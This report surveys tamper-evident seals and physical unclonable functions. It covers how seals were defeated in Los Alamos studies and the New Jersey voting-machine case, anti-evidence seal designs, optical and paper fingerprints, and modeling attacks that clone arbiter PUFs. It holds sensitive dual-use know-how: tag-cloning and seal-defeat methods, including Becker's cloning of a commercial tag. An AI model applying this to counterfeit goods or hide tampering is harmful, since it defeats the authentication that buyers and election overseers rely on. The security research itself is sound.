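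For the 94 seals, the correlation between price and defeat time was 0.08, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so price accounted for less than 1% of the variation in defeat time. The number of seconds per dollar means little, because the most expensive seals in the later samples cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, and a straight line fitted across such a range depends heavily on a few expensive seals. But none of the three samples gave buyers much reason to expect a more expensive seal to be more secure.

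Johnston (2006), in *Tamper-Indicating Seals*, explains that electronic seals did no better because they have more parts to attack and because inspectors rely too much on the electronic reader. If the reader reports that a seal is good, inspectors believe it even when the seal shows obvious physical signs of tampering.

### How far the results apply

The 244 seals were not a random sample. If they had been, the defeat of every seal would mean, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 1.2% of all seals could withstand such attacks. Biased selection is still unlikely to explain the whole result, since half of the seals were in use for critical, high-security purposes.

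There is much less evidence about inspectors. The studies measured how fast a skilled attacker could work, not how often an ordinary inspector would miss the attack. Johnston and Garcia report that sponsors would rarely pay for thorough blind tests, in which inspectors don't know which seals have been attacked, and that most were content to watch a demonstration. When inspectors did take part, their managers often sent the best ones, who were on high alert and often departed from routine procedures. The same attack could fail at a site with well-trained staff and succeed where nobody looks closely.

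Johnston describes two small experiments that suggest inspectors miss a lot of tampering. In one, 72 tamper-detection experts at a conference tried to identify food and drug packages that an undergraduate had opened and closed again. They did no better than guessing.

In the other experiment, the team forged ancient-style clay seals with materials available thousands of years ago. Volunteers misjudged nearly a third of the impressions and called too many genuine ones fakes. The forgeries were 7.5% to 9.5% smaller than the originals because the casts used to make them shrank as they dried. Some volunteers had a genuine impression to compare, but nobody had told them what to look for. Neither experiment used the modern seals in the main studies, so they provide no miss rate for those seals.

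### Cheap changes that few users made

Johnston concluded that defeating a lock or safe is about beating hardware, while defeating a seal is mainly about fooling people. This makes many of the weaknesses cheap to fix. The team judged that 60% of its attacks had simple, inexpensive countermeasures and that another 27% had feasible but more difficult ones. Some involved small changes to the seal. More often, the answer was a change in how people installed and inspected it:

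- Give inspectors an unused seal to hold beside the one they are checking.
- Destroy used seals so that nobody can take parts from them.
- Teach inspectors the likeliest attacks on each type of seal and show them examples.

The percentages are largely the team's own estimates, because sponsors seldom paid for rigorous tests of countermeasures either.

Users almost never made the changes, according to Johnston and colleagues. Some security managers denied that there was a problem, some decided that seals were useless, and others relaxed when they heard that a simple remedy existed but then did not adopt it. Manufacturers were reluctant to tell customers about countermeasures because that would draw attention to the weaknesses and might hurt sales. These accounts all come from the people who broke the seals, and the managers and manufacturers might describe the same conversations differently.

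### Why adhesive labels do badly

Adhesive tapes and labels were the largest group in the 94-seal study, with 28 designs. A good one should be impossible to peel off without visible damage. Some labels have small cuts that make them tear when peeled. In others, the layers separate and leave a word such as "VOID" on the surface.

This works only if the adhesive grips the surface more strongly than the label holds together. Heat or a solvent can weaken the adhesive so that the label comes off whole, as the stickers in the Super Micro case allegedly did. The grip also depends on the surface, so a label that holds well on cardboard may lift easily from a steel cabinet. Hidden printing doesn't help much, because a thief who removes the label intact keeps the printing. Johnston has also testified that an ultraviolet mark is no harder to counterfeit than a visible one.

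Labels are also awkward to inspect. If someone lifts a label and presses it back down, it may look perfect but stick less firmly. The inspector can discover this only by peeling the label off, and then has to apply a new one. *What an expert on seals has to say*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, also mentions comparing the seal with close-up photographs taken just after it was applied. That takes longer than glancing at the serial number, which is the only check many labels get.

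### The New Jersey lawsuit

In 2004 the Coalition for Peace Action, a civic group in Princeton, sued New Jersey over voting machines that kept no paper record. A trial court dismissed the case in January 2005, and an appeals court reinstated it in 2006, according to eWeek's *Princeton Warning on E-Voting Machine Hack*. The machine was the AVC Advantage, made by Sequoia Voting Systems. In 2008, 18 of the state's 21 counties used it, according to The Daily Princetonian's *Report finds New Jersey voting machines flawed* (2008).

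A court order gave Andrew Appel, a Princeton computer scientist, and his colleagues a month to examine the machine's hardware and source code. In *The New Jersey Voting-machine Lawsuit and the AVC Advantage DRE Voting Machine*, Appel, Ginsburg and colleagues describe it as vulnerable to many kinds of attack. The attack relevant to the seals was replacing a memory chip that held the vote-counting software. In *Security Seals on Voting Machines*, Appel (2011) found that he could do this in less than seven minutes, including picking the lock on the cabinet. The altered machine could then miscount votes in one election after another.

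Outsiders had plenty of opportunity to tamper with the machines. Each weighs more than 200 pounds, so counties delivered them up to a week early and left them in school gymnasiums, church basements and other public places. The state relied mainly on seals to show whether anyone had opened the cover over the chips.

### Six sets of seals

New Jersey changed the seals repeatedly during the lawsuit, proposing another set each time the plaintiffs' experts reported how to defeat one.

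| Date | Seals | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2008 | A plastic strap on the vote cartridge, and nothing meant for the chip cover | Appel removed the cover with one county's strap still in place |
| November 2008 | Added tape, a wire seal and a cap over a screw | Appel defeated all of them |
| December 2008 | Four new seals, never used in an election | Appel removed and replaced all of them in court in under 45 minutes |
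| March 2009 | Six kinds of seal in nine places, some with added glue | Johnston demonstrated defeats of all of them in court |
| August 2009 | A manufacturer announced that the state had chosen its products | It later emerged that the state had not selected any seals |
| 2010 | A court-ordered procedure for seals still to be chosen | The state missed the deadline |

Appel had never defeated a seal before the case. On Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton blog, he wrote that he worked out how to defeat the November 2008 set of seals after about a day of experiments in his basement. His success is in one way stronger evidence of how easily seals can be defeated than the Los Alamos figures, which came from professionals.

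Some of the designs put the identifying number in the wrong place. The cap over the screw had two parts, and only the top had a number. An attacker could destroy the unnumbered base, buy another for less than a dollar and put the original top on it. The number would still match the records.

The numbers weren't always unique. One strap bore the number 0000585, and the county that used it had about 800 machines. Appel inferred that the manufacturer restarted its numbering from zero for each order, so an attacker could buy a batch with the same numbers. He adds that many manufacturers will sell seals numbered in any range a customer asks for.

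During the trial, Appel handed Judge Linda Feinberg two plastic padlock seals, one of which he had opened. She said, "For the record, I can't see any difference." In her written opinion, she later described the marks on the opened seal as visible but subtle. An inspector who had seen an example would have been more likely to notice them.

The March 2009 set included a tape so sticky that the state's director of elections ruined nine pieces before he got a usable one. Even that piece had gaps that an inspector could mistake for tampering. Removing the residue took so much solvent that the fumes drove the judge's clerk out of the courtroom. Johnston testified that he had never seen so many seals on one system, and that even nuclear safeguards used three at most. He thought the extra seals made the machine less secure, because inspectors would have more seals to learn about and less time for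 each one.

### No rules for checking or responding

Appel lists eight conditions that seals must meet to give effective protection. A seal must be difficult to remove and put back, and difficult to replace with another. It must be in place whenever an attacker could reach the machine, and the attacker must not be able to get round it. The other four conditions depend on people, who must keep secure records of the seal numbers, inspect the seals regularly, train the inspectors, and act on what the inspectors find.

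New Jersey met none of these last four conditions in the years before the trial. Poll workers were supposed to write down each strap's number when they cut it off, but only half of the 50 reports in a sample from February 2008 had the number. The rest had a blank space or the machine's number instead. That November, Appel and other observers visited five polling places, and at two of them the workers left the seals on the floor.

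The poll workers had received two hours of training, none of it specific to seals. They didn't have the list of correct numbers, so they couldn't have spotted a substitute seal. In advice on election security, Johnston and Warner call it a mistake to assume that nobody has tampered with a seal unless it is obviously smashed or torn.

No county clerk refused to certify an election because of the missing numbers. But the right response to a broken seal is hard to define. Ignoring it makes the inspection pointless, while throwing out the votes on that machine lets a vandal with a pair of scissors cancel votes without touching the software. Appel considers this a fundamental problem with using seals to protect elections.

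In February 2010 Judge Feinberg accepted that the state's new seals would improve protection, but she ordered the state to write a procedure for using them, with training and proper records, by 6 July. The state missed the deadline, and by a hearing in late September it had hired a training company but still hadn't chosen the seals. A year later Boing Boing's *New Jersey e-voting coverup* (2011) reported Appel's charge that the state had not effectively carried out the court's security measures.

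Cost may have been one obstacle. In his report for the case, Johnston estimated that inspecting the proposed seals on 10,000 machines would cost over $100,000 per election, or about $10 a machine. Training would have cost extra and required separate materials for each kind of seal.

Appel thought the judge was too optimistic about what a good procedure could achieve. Staff had to open the cover every year or two to change batteries, so an insider could replace a chip while the seals were legitimately off. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory had also shown that they could alter votes through the machine's front panel, which none of the seals covered. Appel was an expert for the side that wanted to get rid of the machines, but these objections don't depend on his skill at defeating seals, because both attacks would work even if the seals were perfect.

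Election officials choose the seals, keep the machines and inspect them, but unlike a company guarding its own cargo, they also have to convince the losing candidates and the public. Appel argues that for the public to judge the result, the parties' witnesses would need training on the particular seals in use. He knew of no place that had tried this.

### Anti-evidence seals

Johnston's team proposed the anti-evidence seal, which erases a secret at the first opening and so leaves a thief no evidence to hide, as a better design. Its Time Trap prototype works as follows:

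1. When someone switches it on, the device chooses a random number between 1 and 65,535 as its key. The owner keeps a copy.
2. Each minute it uses the key and the time to calculate a new two-letter code, which it doesn't display.
3. When a sensor detects that the container is open, the device shows the time and the current code. It erases the key within microseconds.
4. The inspector reports the time and code to headquarters, which uses its copy of the key to check them.

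The code has two letters, each from a set of 13, so there are 169 possible codes. A thief who fits a replacement seal has a 1 in 169 chance, or about 0.6%, of guessing the code for the minute when the inspector will open the container. That chance would be too high if a gang were robbing hundreds of containers, but a longer code is easy to add. With a four-byte secret, the chance falls to 1 in 4.3 billion.

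The Time Trap also exposes a lazy inspector, because the inspector can't report the code without opening the container. In New Jersey, it would have revealed an invented seal number if someone at headquarters had compared the reports with the expected codes.

Another prototype, for lorries, speaks one of 135 slogans of an imaginary haulage company, such as "We'll make it fit!" If the inspector hears the wrong slogan, someone has been inside the lorry. The team chose speech over an automatic reader to keep inspectors attentive to the cargo.

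Erasing a secret protects against a thief only if the sensors detect the thief. The basic Time Trap senses light, and extra sensors for movement, heat or magnetic fields would make it harder to fool but more expensive. An employee who copies the key before the journey can program a replacement seal that passes inspection. Someone else could tamper with the seal before it is installed, or leave the door open at installation so that an accomplice can empty the container and close it later. Johnston's 2005 list of attacks on seals in general includes both of these methods.

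The team rated the Time Trap's security as high but said its ratings were speculative because none of the prototypes was fully developed. The ratings also came from the inventors, a conflict of interest that Johnston and Garcia had criticised in other people's tests.

The Time Trap can also give false alarms. It erases its key when its battery runs low, because some attacks on electronic seals involve cutting the power. The inspector can't reliably tell a worn-out battery from tampering, so the owner still needs a rule for what to do when the code is wrong.

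## Optical fingerprints: scattering tokens, paper and anti-counterfeiting tags

An optical fingerprint is a material with so much random fine structure that the way it scatters light is hard to reproduce. Unlike the Time Trap, it doesn't depend on a secret number or a charged battery. The hematite tag designed for START is one example. In 2002 Ravikanth Pappu and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described another in the journal *Science*, a small block of epoxy that scatters laser light. They called it a "physical one-way function", and it became the model for later PUFs.

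### The epoxy token

The token was 10 millimetres square and 2.5 millimetres thick, and contained glass spheres 0.5 to 0.8 millimetres across. Its materials cost about a cent. When a laser shines into the block, the light takes many paths between the spheres. Waves that arrive in step produce bright spots and those that arrive out of step cancel out, which creates a grainy image called a *speckle pattern*. The challenge is the angle and position of the laser beam, and the response is the speckle pattern, reduced to 2,400 bits.

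The team computed the bits with a Gabor filter, which measures how strongly stripes of a given width and direction appear at each place in the image. Each bit records whether the filter's output at one place is positive or negative. Daugman, who designed the iris-recognition system, had extended the filter to two-dimensional images.

Pappu and colleagues made four tokens and read each at 144 angles, which gave 576 strings of bits. They then handled the tokens, read them again and set the threshold at 41% of the bits.

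| | Same token and angle | Different token or angle |
|---|---|---|
| Mean share of differing bits | 25% | 50% |
| Standard deviation | 6.9 percentage points | 3.3 percentage points |
| Probability of error | false rejection, about 1 in 100 | false acceptance, about 1 in 340 |

The false acceptance rate in the table is calculated from the reported spread, assuming a normal distribution. That spread matched what 233 independent coin tosses would produce, and 233 is about a tenth of the number of bits.

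These error rates are too high for a bank card, but the inspector can read the token at several angles. If the errors at four angles were independent, averaging the four distances would reduce false rejections to about 1 in 700,000 and false acceptances to about 1 in 50 million. The false rejection figure is probably optimistic, because a token that sits badly in its mount will give poor readings at every angle.

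The token also revealed tampering. After the team drilled a hole about half a millimetre wide and a millimetre deep, 46% of the bits changed, so the token failed the test. The team suggested casting a treaty-verification sensor in such a material so that inspectors could check the sensor's identity and condition along with its measurements.

### The case against copying and simulation

An attacker could map the spheres by slicing or scanning the token. Building a copy from the map would be much harder, because moving the spheres by less than a micrometre can change the speckle pattern completely. In 2002 the best methods for making tiny three-dimensional devices could build five layers, and Pappu and colleagues estimated that a copy would need tens of thousands of layers.

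An attacker could try to calculate a token's responses instead of building a copy. The team estimated that simulating the light's path through a solid block token would take about 10²⁶ operations. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, roughly the speed of today's fastest supercomputers, would need about three years. Flat optical PUFs have become popular because they are stable and suit industrial production, but *Quantifying the Sensitivity and Unclonability of Optical Physical Unclonable Functions* (2022) notes that they are much easier to simulate exactly.

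Storage no longer stops an attacker from recording every response. Pappu and colleagues estimated that this would take at least 10¹⁴ bits, or 12.5 terabytes, which now fits on one hard disk. The main obstacle is time, because reading about 24 billion distinguishable responses would take months.

### When the attacker controls the reader

If the token's owner supplies the reader, he can send recorded responses instead of measuring the token. To prevent this, Pappu and colleagues proposed using each challenge only once, as in the bank-card example. The owner could still relay the challenge to a token elsewhere, or answer without the token if he has learned to predict its responses.

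Rührmair, Hilgers and colleagues (2013), in *Optical PUFs Reloaded*, tested whether machine learning could predict the responses of tokens like Pappu's. They recorded 100,000 images from each of three tokens, but all their attempts failed. One standard method got individual bits wrong about half the time, no better than guessing. The team thinks one reason is that the laser lights up mainly a cone inside the token, so beams at different positions pass through different material and their responses have little in common. This is useful evidence, but it comes from one team, and machine learning has improved a lot since 2013.

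The same team found that simple changes to the beam width and the size of the spheres increased the number of independent challenges about 24-fold. Adding a second laser of another colour was much less useful. The camera records the sum of the two speckle patterns, so an attacker can measure each laser's pattern separately and add them.

### Predicting the responses of built-in tokens

Reading a loose token requires a precise and expensive positioning system. Rührmair and colleagues therefore built a prototype that had no moving parts and could be made small enough to fit inside a device. The prototype had an enormous number of possible challenges, but they were able to predict its responses.

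The weakness comes from the way light waves add. Suppose a challenge switches each of *n* small beams on or off. Let *cᵢ* be 1 if beam *i* is on and 0 if it is off, and let *tᵢ* be a complex number that describes how the token carries that beam to one pixel of the camera. The brightness of the pixel is

brightness = |Σ*cᵢtᵢ*|² = Σ*wᵢⱼcᵢcⱼ*

where the second sum covers every pair of beams with *i* ≤ *j*. The weights *wᵢⱼ* depend only on the token. With 64 beams there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ challenges, but each pixel has only 2,080 weights. An attacker who records a few thousand images can estimate the weights with linear regression, a standard statistical method, and then calculate the response to any challenge. *Linear and non-linear machine learning attacks on physical unclonable functions* (2023) describes a similar conversion of the challenges into a quadratic form that better matches the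 physics.

In *Polynomial Bounds for Learning Noisy Optical Physical Unclonable Functions*, Albright, Gelfand and Dixon (2023) proved that an attacker can learn a class of optical PUFs to any desired accuracy even from noisy responses, under mild assumptions about the noise and the challenges. The number of responses needed grows only polynomially with the size of the PUF. In the noise-free example above, doubling the number of beams from 64 to 128 roughly quadruples the number of weights but squares the number of possible challenges.

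The attack by Rührmair and colleagues needed the raw camera images. A manufacturer could keep these inside the device and release only processed bits, but the security would then depend, as it does with a stored key, on electronics that the attacker may own and open.

Another answer is to use a nonlinear material, in which light waves do not simply add. Pappu and colleagues noted in 2002 that their token was linear, and proposed a material that responds to two photons at once, which would make the number of independent challenges grow exponentially. In 2013, Rührmair and colleagues still described the search for a suitable material as an open problem. Pavanello, O'Connor and colleagues review newer light-based PUFs, some of them nonlinear, and claim only that they may resist machine learning better. A nonlinear material rules out the simple formula above, but another model might still work.

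### Duplicates made by the manufacturer

Pappu's argument against physical copying depended on the assumption that nobody could control a token's fine structure. In *Clones of the Unclonable* (2022), Marakis, Rührmair and colleagues showed that a manufacturer who designs the structure in advance can make near-duplicates. They used a laser to print 99 polymer cubes, each 15 micrometres wide, from the same random design. They discarded 36 that were visibly damaged and compared the other 63.

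After conversion to bits with a Gabor filter, the duplicates' speckle patterns differed from those of a chosen original in about 30% of the bits on average, while the patterns of cubes with different designs differed in 48%. The average duplicate would therefore be accepted under Pappu's threshold of 41%.

A better reader might still tell duplicates from the original. In Rührmair and colleagues' 2013 set-up, only about 6% of the bits changed when the positioning system moved away and returned. A threshold of 20% would accept such readings and reject a typical duplicate. But their token never left its holder during the test, so readings in everyday use would be noisier. Marakis and colleagues doubt that such a strict test would be practical.

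The duplicates were also tiny. Pappu's token had about 74 million times the volume of one cube, and Marakis and colleagues could match the cubes closely only by printing them in the same production run. They maintain that an outsider who has a cube but not its design still can't copy it. Slicing would damage the polymer. X-ray measurements of how strongly the material bends light have errors of around 10%, but changes of less than 1% can alter the speckle pattern.

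A buyer who gets tokens from an untrusted manufacturer can't assume that each is unique, since the manufacturer could keep or sell a duplicate. It is safer for the inspector to make the token herself from randomly mixed material, as the START inspectors would have done on the missile.

Some researchers now want matching tokens. *Noise-limited secret key agreement with twin optical physically unclonable functions* (2026) studies how two parties who each hold one of a matching pair could agree on a secret key, which could avoid storing a list of challenges and responses or sending a token from one party to the other. But if two objects carry matching tokens, an inspector can't use the tokens to tell them apart.

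### Fingerprints in blank paper

Some objects already have a fingerprint and need no added token. A sheet of paper, for example, is a tangled mat of wood fibres. In *Fingerprinting Blank Paper Using Commodity Scanners*, Clarkson, Weyrich and colleagues (2009) identified individual sheets from this texture with an ordinary flatbed scanner.

The scanner's lamp lights the page from one side, so a slope facing the lamp looks brighter than one facing away. The team scanned each sheet four times, turning it 90 degrees between scans. Subtracting two scans taken in opposite directions cancels the parts of the image that do not depend on the slope, leaving a measure of how steeply the surface tilts along that direction. The other two scans give the tilt in the perpendicular direction.

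The program then chooses 100 small patches of the page and compares the slopes in each patch with 32 random templates. Each comparison produces one bit, which records whether the slopes mostly agree or disagree with the template, for a total of 3,200 bits.

The stored fingerprint contains a hash of these bits rather than the bits themselves, along with error-correction data and the random seed that determines the patches and templates. A printer can put the fingerprint on the sheet as a barcode, with a digital signature from the issuer, so that someone can check a ticket without contacting a database. A forger who has only the barcode does not learn what texture to produce.

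To test the method on ordinary copy paper, the team scanned five sheets five times each. Scans of the same sheet differed in at most 177 bits, and scans of different sheets differed in at least 1,490. They also mistreated the paper:

| Treatment | Mean bits that differ, same sheet | Share of 3,200 bits | Calculated chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 3.1% | 1 in 10¹⁴⁸ |
| Pen scribbles over about 8% of the test area | 286 | 8.9% | 1 in 10⁴⁷ |
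| Printed text over about 13% of the test area | 562 | 17.6% | 1 in 10³⁸ |
| Soaking for five minutes, drying and ironing | 570 | 17.8% | not given |

The method clearly works on damaged paper, but the team calculated the probabilities in the last column from where bell curves fitted to the results crossed, rather than measuring error rates directly. The 12,000 comparisons in the test on untreated copy paper reused the same 25 scans with 40 different seeds, and five sheets make only ten different pairs. With an error-correcting code strong enough for rough handling, Clarkson and colleagues verified 95% of the test documents. At that rate, a ticket office would see one document in 20 fail, far more often than an error with odds of 1 in 10³⁸.

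Forgery is harder to assess. A forger has to reproduce the whole surface unless he has the original and knows which patches the verifier will check, in which case he only has to get those right. The team tried printing small dots on a sheet to change its slopes. Their office printer could place dots very precisely, but the smallest dot was about a tenth of a millimetre wide, and each one changed the surrounding surface unpredictably. They left open whether a forger could gain enough control this way.

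Replaying a scan is much easier than forging the paper. Clarkson and colleagues suggest that people selling tickets online could prove they have a ticket by scanning it and uploading the result. But a seller who keeps the scans can upload them again after selling the ticket. Asking for different patches each time doesn't prevent this, because the saved scans contain the whole page. The epoxy token is better protected against replay because each laser position requires another physical measurement. Paper fingerprints are more reliable when the person checking the ticket operates the scanner.

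The method can also identify people who expect to be anonymous. An official who scanned blank ballots before handing them out could later match a completed ballot to the voter who received it.

### The terahertz tag that reads its own glue

A paper fingerprint still matches if someone moves a genuine label to another product. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Packageless Anti-Tampering Tag Utilizing Unclonable Sub-THz Wave Scattering*, tried to prevent this by using the glue as the fingerprint. The idea came partly from a car wash that identified members by a windscreen tag made of fragile paper, according to MIT News' *This tiny, tamper-proof ID tag can authenticate almost anything*. A solvent might remove even a fragile paper tag intact.

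The MIT tag is a 4.2-square-millimetre chip powered by light. The glue under it contains metal particles about 0.3 millimetres across. The reader sends 263-gigahertz waves, which are about a millimetre long, much shorter than those ordinary radio tags use. The chip directs some of this energy down into the glue, where the particles scatter it, then collects part of what returns and sends it back to the reader. It repeats this for 16 combinations of sending and receiving points. Peeling off the chip should disturb the particles and change the readings.

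To test this, the researchers mounted the chip over a hole in a circuit board and pressed different samples of glue and iron powder against its underside. They did not peel off a tag. On average, readings from different samples were 3.6 times as far apart as repeated readings of the same sample, and averaging three measurements raised the ratio to 5.5. They trained a neural network on 820 pairs of readings and tested it on another 153. It was right on 99.34% of the test pairs, which corresponds to one mistake.

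With one mistake in 153 pairs, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they need more data. The test also compared separately made samples, whereas a thief would try to keep the original glue as undisturbed as possible, perhaps by removing a thin piece of the surface along with the tag. When the designers claim that nobody can duplicate the response, they assume that the counterfeiter destroys the glue layer. They report no attack by an outside team.

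The reader must be within about 4 centimetres of the tag and no more than 10 degrees off its axis. This suits an inspector checking a server by hand but not a gate that checks passing lorries. Han's *MIT Anti-Tampering THz-ID Technology* describes the MIT group's earlier tag, which contained a circuit for cryptographic authentication. Combining the two designs would let an inspector check both that the chip holds the right key and that it is still glued where the vendor put it.

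### Gold particles for chip packages

Researchers at Purdue University proposed a fingerprint for detecting counterfeit or altered computer chips. They dried a drop of water containing gold particles 75 nanometres wide on silicon, which left the particles in random positions. The particles appear as bright spots under a microscope lit from the side. A program records the sizes of the spots and the distances between them, which stay the same if the next photograph is shifted or rotated.

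Normal wear can also move the particles, so the inspector has to distinguish wear from tampering. Wilson, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Authentication through residual attention-based processing of tampered optical responses*, trained a neural network called RAPTOR to do this from the 56 largest spots. It was right 97.6% of the time, compared with 91.2%, 58.2% and 54.9% for three standard ways of comparing patterns.

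The team simulated all of the tampering on a computer. The program imitated wear by moving each particle a small random distance. For an attack, it also tore the surface along a random line and filled the gap with new particles at the original density. The team made real gold patterns, but only on bare silicon, and did not sand, heat or reopen an actual chip package.

An accuracy of 97.6% would also produce many false alarms if tampering is rare. Suppose one chip in 1,000 has been altered and the network is wrong 2.4% of the time on both good and altered chips. In a batch of a million, it would catch 976 of the 1,000 altered chips but also raise about 24,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 26 would be real, so the flagged chips would need a second test.

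The simulation didn't include a forger who copies the whole pattern onto another chip. Wilson and colleagues argue that reproducing many particles with the right sizes and positions is extremely difficult. But their model of normal wear typically moves a particle by about 5% of the image width, or roughly 3 micrometres. If a real inspector allowed that much movement, a forger would only need to match the spots' apparent sizes and place them to within a few micrometres. Chip factories routinely position features far more precisely than that.

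Purdue Research Foundation, which licenses the university's inventions, rates the technology at readiness level 4, which usually means it has been validated in a laboratory. Wilson and colleagues report no independent attack on it. They have not released the code while they seek to license it, so an outside red team would have to rebuild the system from the published description.

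## The arbiter PUF and its mathematical clones

The gold particles identify a chip's package, and someone has to read them with a microscope. A circuit PUF uses random differences in the chip's own wires and transistors, so the chip can send its response to a challenge as ordinary data over its usual connections. The best-known design, the arbiter PUF, accepts an enormous number of challenges, but an attacker who records a few hundred responses can predict most of the rest.

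### A chip with no stored key

Gassend, Clarke and colleagues (2002), in *Silicon Physical Random Functions*, wanted to replace the secret keys in smart cards, because protecting a stored key from someone who holds the card was difficult and expensive. Delays in wires and transistors vary randomly by 5% or more, even between chips of the same design. The issuer would check each card against a list of recorded responses, as in the bank-card example. The owner could lend the card to a friend without worrying that the friend would copy a key.

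Their test circuit sent a signal round a loop and counted the laps. Heating a chip from 25 to 50 °C changed the count by about 5%, which would have hidden the differences between chips. The team therefore divided one loop's count by that of another loop on the same chip. Heating changed this ratio by only 0.01%, while the ratio still differed between chips by 0.5% to 3%. They estimated that ten loops would be enough to distinguish 10 billion chips.

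They thought the most plausible attack was a "virtual counterfeit", a computer model that calculates the chip's responses. They expected it to be hard to build because it would need every delay to within 0.01%. But their measurements of all 4,096 paths through a simple 12-stage circuit suggested otherwise, because each path's delay matched the sum of its parts' delays to within the noise. They conceded that an attacker might break such a circuit by summing the delays of its parts, and proposed a more complicated one in which the signals affect each other.

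### The race

Members of the same group published the arbiter PUF in 2004. It replaces the lap counter with a race:

1. The verifier sends a challenge, for example 64 bits for a chip with 64 stages.
2. The chip starts two electrical signals at the same moment, one on an upper track and one on a lower track.
3. At each stage, a challenge bit of 0 lets the signals go straight on, and a 1 makes them swap tracks.
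4. After the last stage, a latch called the arbiter records which track's signal arrived first. The response is 1 for the upper track and 0 for the lower.

The two tracks have the same layout, so every race would be a tie if manufacturing were perfect. Manufacturing variations make one track faster by a few trillionths of a second, which decides the winner.

### A three-stage example

Suppose the *lead* is the number of picoseconds (trillionths of a second) by which the signal on the upper track is ahead. A straight stage adds a fixed amount to the lead. A crossed stage first reverses the lead's sign, because the signals have changed places, and then adds a different fixed amount. The amounts in this example are invented:

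| Stage | Added when straight (δ⁰) | Added when crossed (δ¹) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −2 |
| 2 | −3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | −4 |

For challenge 101, the signals cross at stage 1, which gives a lead of −2. They go straight through stage 2, so the lead becomes −2 − 3 = −5. Stage 3 reverses this to 5 and adds −4, so the upper signal wins by 1 picosecond and the response is 1.

The same calculation fits in one formula:

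response = sign of *w*·Φ(*c*) = sign of (*w*₁Φ₁ + *w*₂Φ₂ + *w*₃Φ₃ + *w*₄)

A positive sign means a response of 1, and a negative sign means 0. The numbers Φ depend only on the challenge *c*, so anyone can calculate them. Φᵢ is 1 if the signals cross an even number of times from stage *i* to the end, and −1 if they cross an odd number of times. The weights *w* depend only on the chip:

- *w*₁ = (δ⁰₁ − δ¹₁)/2 = 3
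- *w*₂ = (δ⁰₁ + δ¹₁ + δ⁰₂ − δ¹₂)/2 = −1
- *w*₃ = (δ⁰₂ + δ¹₂ + δ⁰₃ − δ¹₃)/2 = 2
- *w*₄ = (δ⁰₃ + δ¹₃)/2 = −1

For 101, the values of Φ are 1, −1 and −1, so the sum is 3 + 1 − 2 − 1 = 1, as before. Four other challenges show how an attacker can use the formula without knowing the weights:

| Challenge | Φ₁, Φ₂, Φ₃ | Lead | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 010 | −1, −1, 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 011 | 1, 1, −1 | −1 | 0 |
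| 110 | 1, −1, 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 111 | −1, 1, −1 | −7 | 0 |

In any three-stage arbiter PUF, the lead for 111 equals the lead for 010 plus the lead for 011 minus the lead for 110. An attacker who has seen the responses to 010, 011 and 110 knows that the first two leads are negative and the third is positive. The lead for 111 must then be negative, so he can predict that the response to 111 is 0 without trying it.

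A 64-stage device has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ challenges, but only 65 weights determine all its responses. The linear optical tokens had the same weakness. An attacker can find the weights with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that starts with a guess and adjusts it until the formula reproduces the recorded responses.

### How many responses the attack needs

Researchers had attacked the plain arbiter PUF by 2005. In *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* (2010), Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues measured how much harder the attack became as the device grew, and extended it to stronger designs. The main one was the XOR arbiter PUF, which sends the same challenge to several arbiter PUFs and combines their responses into one bit. The attacker sees only this combined bit, which is 1 if an odd number of the responses are 1.

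| Design | Stages | Responses recorded | Computing time | Accuracy on new challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64 | 640 | 0.01 seconds | 95% |
| Plain | 64 | 18,050 | 0.6 seconds | 99.9% |
| Plain | 128 | 39,200 | 2.1 seconds | 99.9% |
| XOR of 4 | 64 | 12,000 | 3 minutes 42 seconds | 99% |
| XOR of 5 | 64 | 80,000 | 2 hours 8 minutes | 99% |
| XOR of 6 | 64 | 200,000 | 31 hours | 99% |
| XOR of 5 | 128 | 500,000 | 16 hours 36 minutes | 99% |

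The computer cost less than €1,000. An accuracy of 95% is enough for fraud, because a genuine 64-stage device changes about 5% of its responses when the temperature shifts by 45 °C, and the verifier has to tolerate that.

For the plain design, an attacker needs roughly 0.5 × (*k* + 1)/ε responses, where *k* is the number of stages and ε is the model's error rate. Doubling the number of stages therefore only about doubles the number of responses needed. Combining several arbiters gives more protection. A model of six arbiters has only 390 weights, but the search for them often settles on a poor set and has to start again. The team reported no successful attack on six arbiters with 128 stages, and thought eight with 512 stages were out of reach.

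A designer can't keep adding arbiters, because the combined bit is wrong whenever an odd number of them are wrong. If each one is wrong 5% of the time, the combined bit from six is wrong about 23% of the time.

Rührmair and colleagues also attacked feed-forward designs, in which the signal that is ahead partway through the race determines how some of the later switches are set. Their best model of a 64-stage device with seven feed-forward loops was 99.4% accurate, whereas a real chip of that kind repeated only about 90% of its responses when conditions changed.

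All these attacks used simulated chips with randomly chosen delays, which might have made the attacks too easy. But when the team deliberately corrupted some of the recorded responses from XOR designs, the attack still worked when given three or four times as many responses. Becker's *The Gap Between Promise and Reality* reports that the team later confirmed its results on real chips.

### Becker's attack on a commercial tag

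Becker attacked a PUF-based radio tag that was already on sale in 2015. It cost a few cents in bulk, and its makers promoted it for authenticating medicines and luxury goods, controlling access and making payments. The tag contained one 64-stage arbiter PUF. To produce each response bit, it ran four races with different challenges and XORed the results. It sent 256 of these bits in each exchange with a reader.

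Becker collected enough data in four exchanges, which took 172 milliseconds. A laptop then needed about 40 seconds to find the weights. The model was right 85.8% of the time, close to the 87.5% that a genuine tag achieved, and the attack worked on all ten tags he tried. He loaded the model into a programmable card that cost less than $25, and the supplier's test software accepted it as genuine. He could also read a tag through a wallet in someone's back pocket.

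The tag's security system already depended on such a model. Each tag carried an encrypted copy of the model's weights so that a reader could check responses without contacting a database. Anyone with the decryption key could therefore make a software copy of any tag. The design meant the verifier didn't have to keep a list of responses, but it brought back the secret key that the PUF was supposed to replace.

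### Learning from unstable responses

Becker also found a way to attack much larger XOR designs by sending the same challenge several times. If the response sometimes changes, the race was probably close. A steady response suggests that one signal won by a wide margin. The attacker therefore learns something about the size of the lead as well as its sign.

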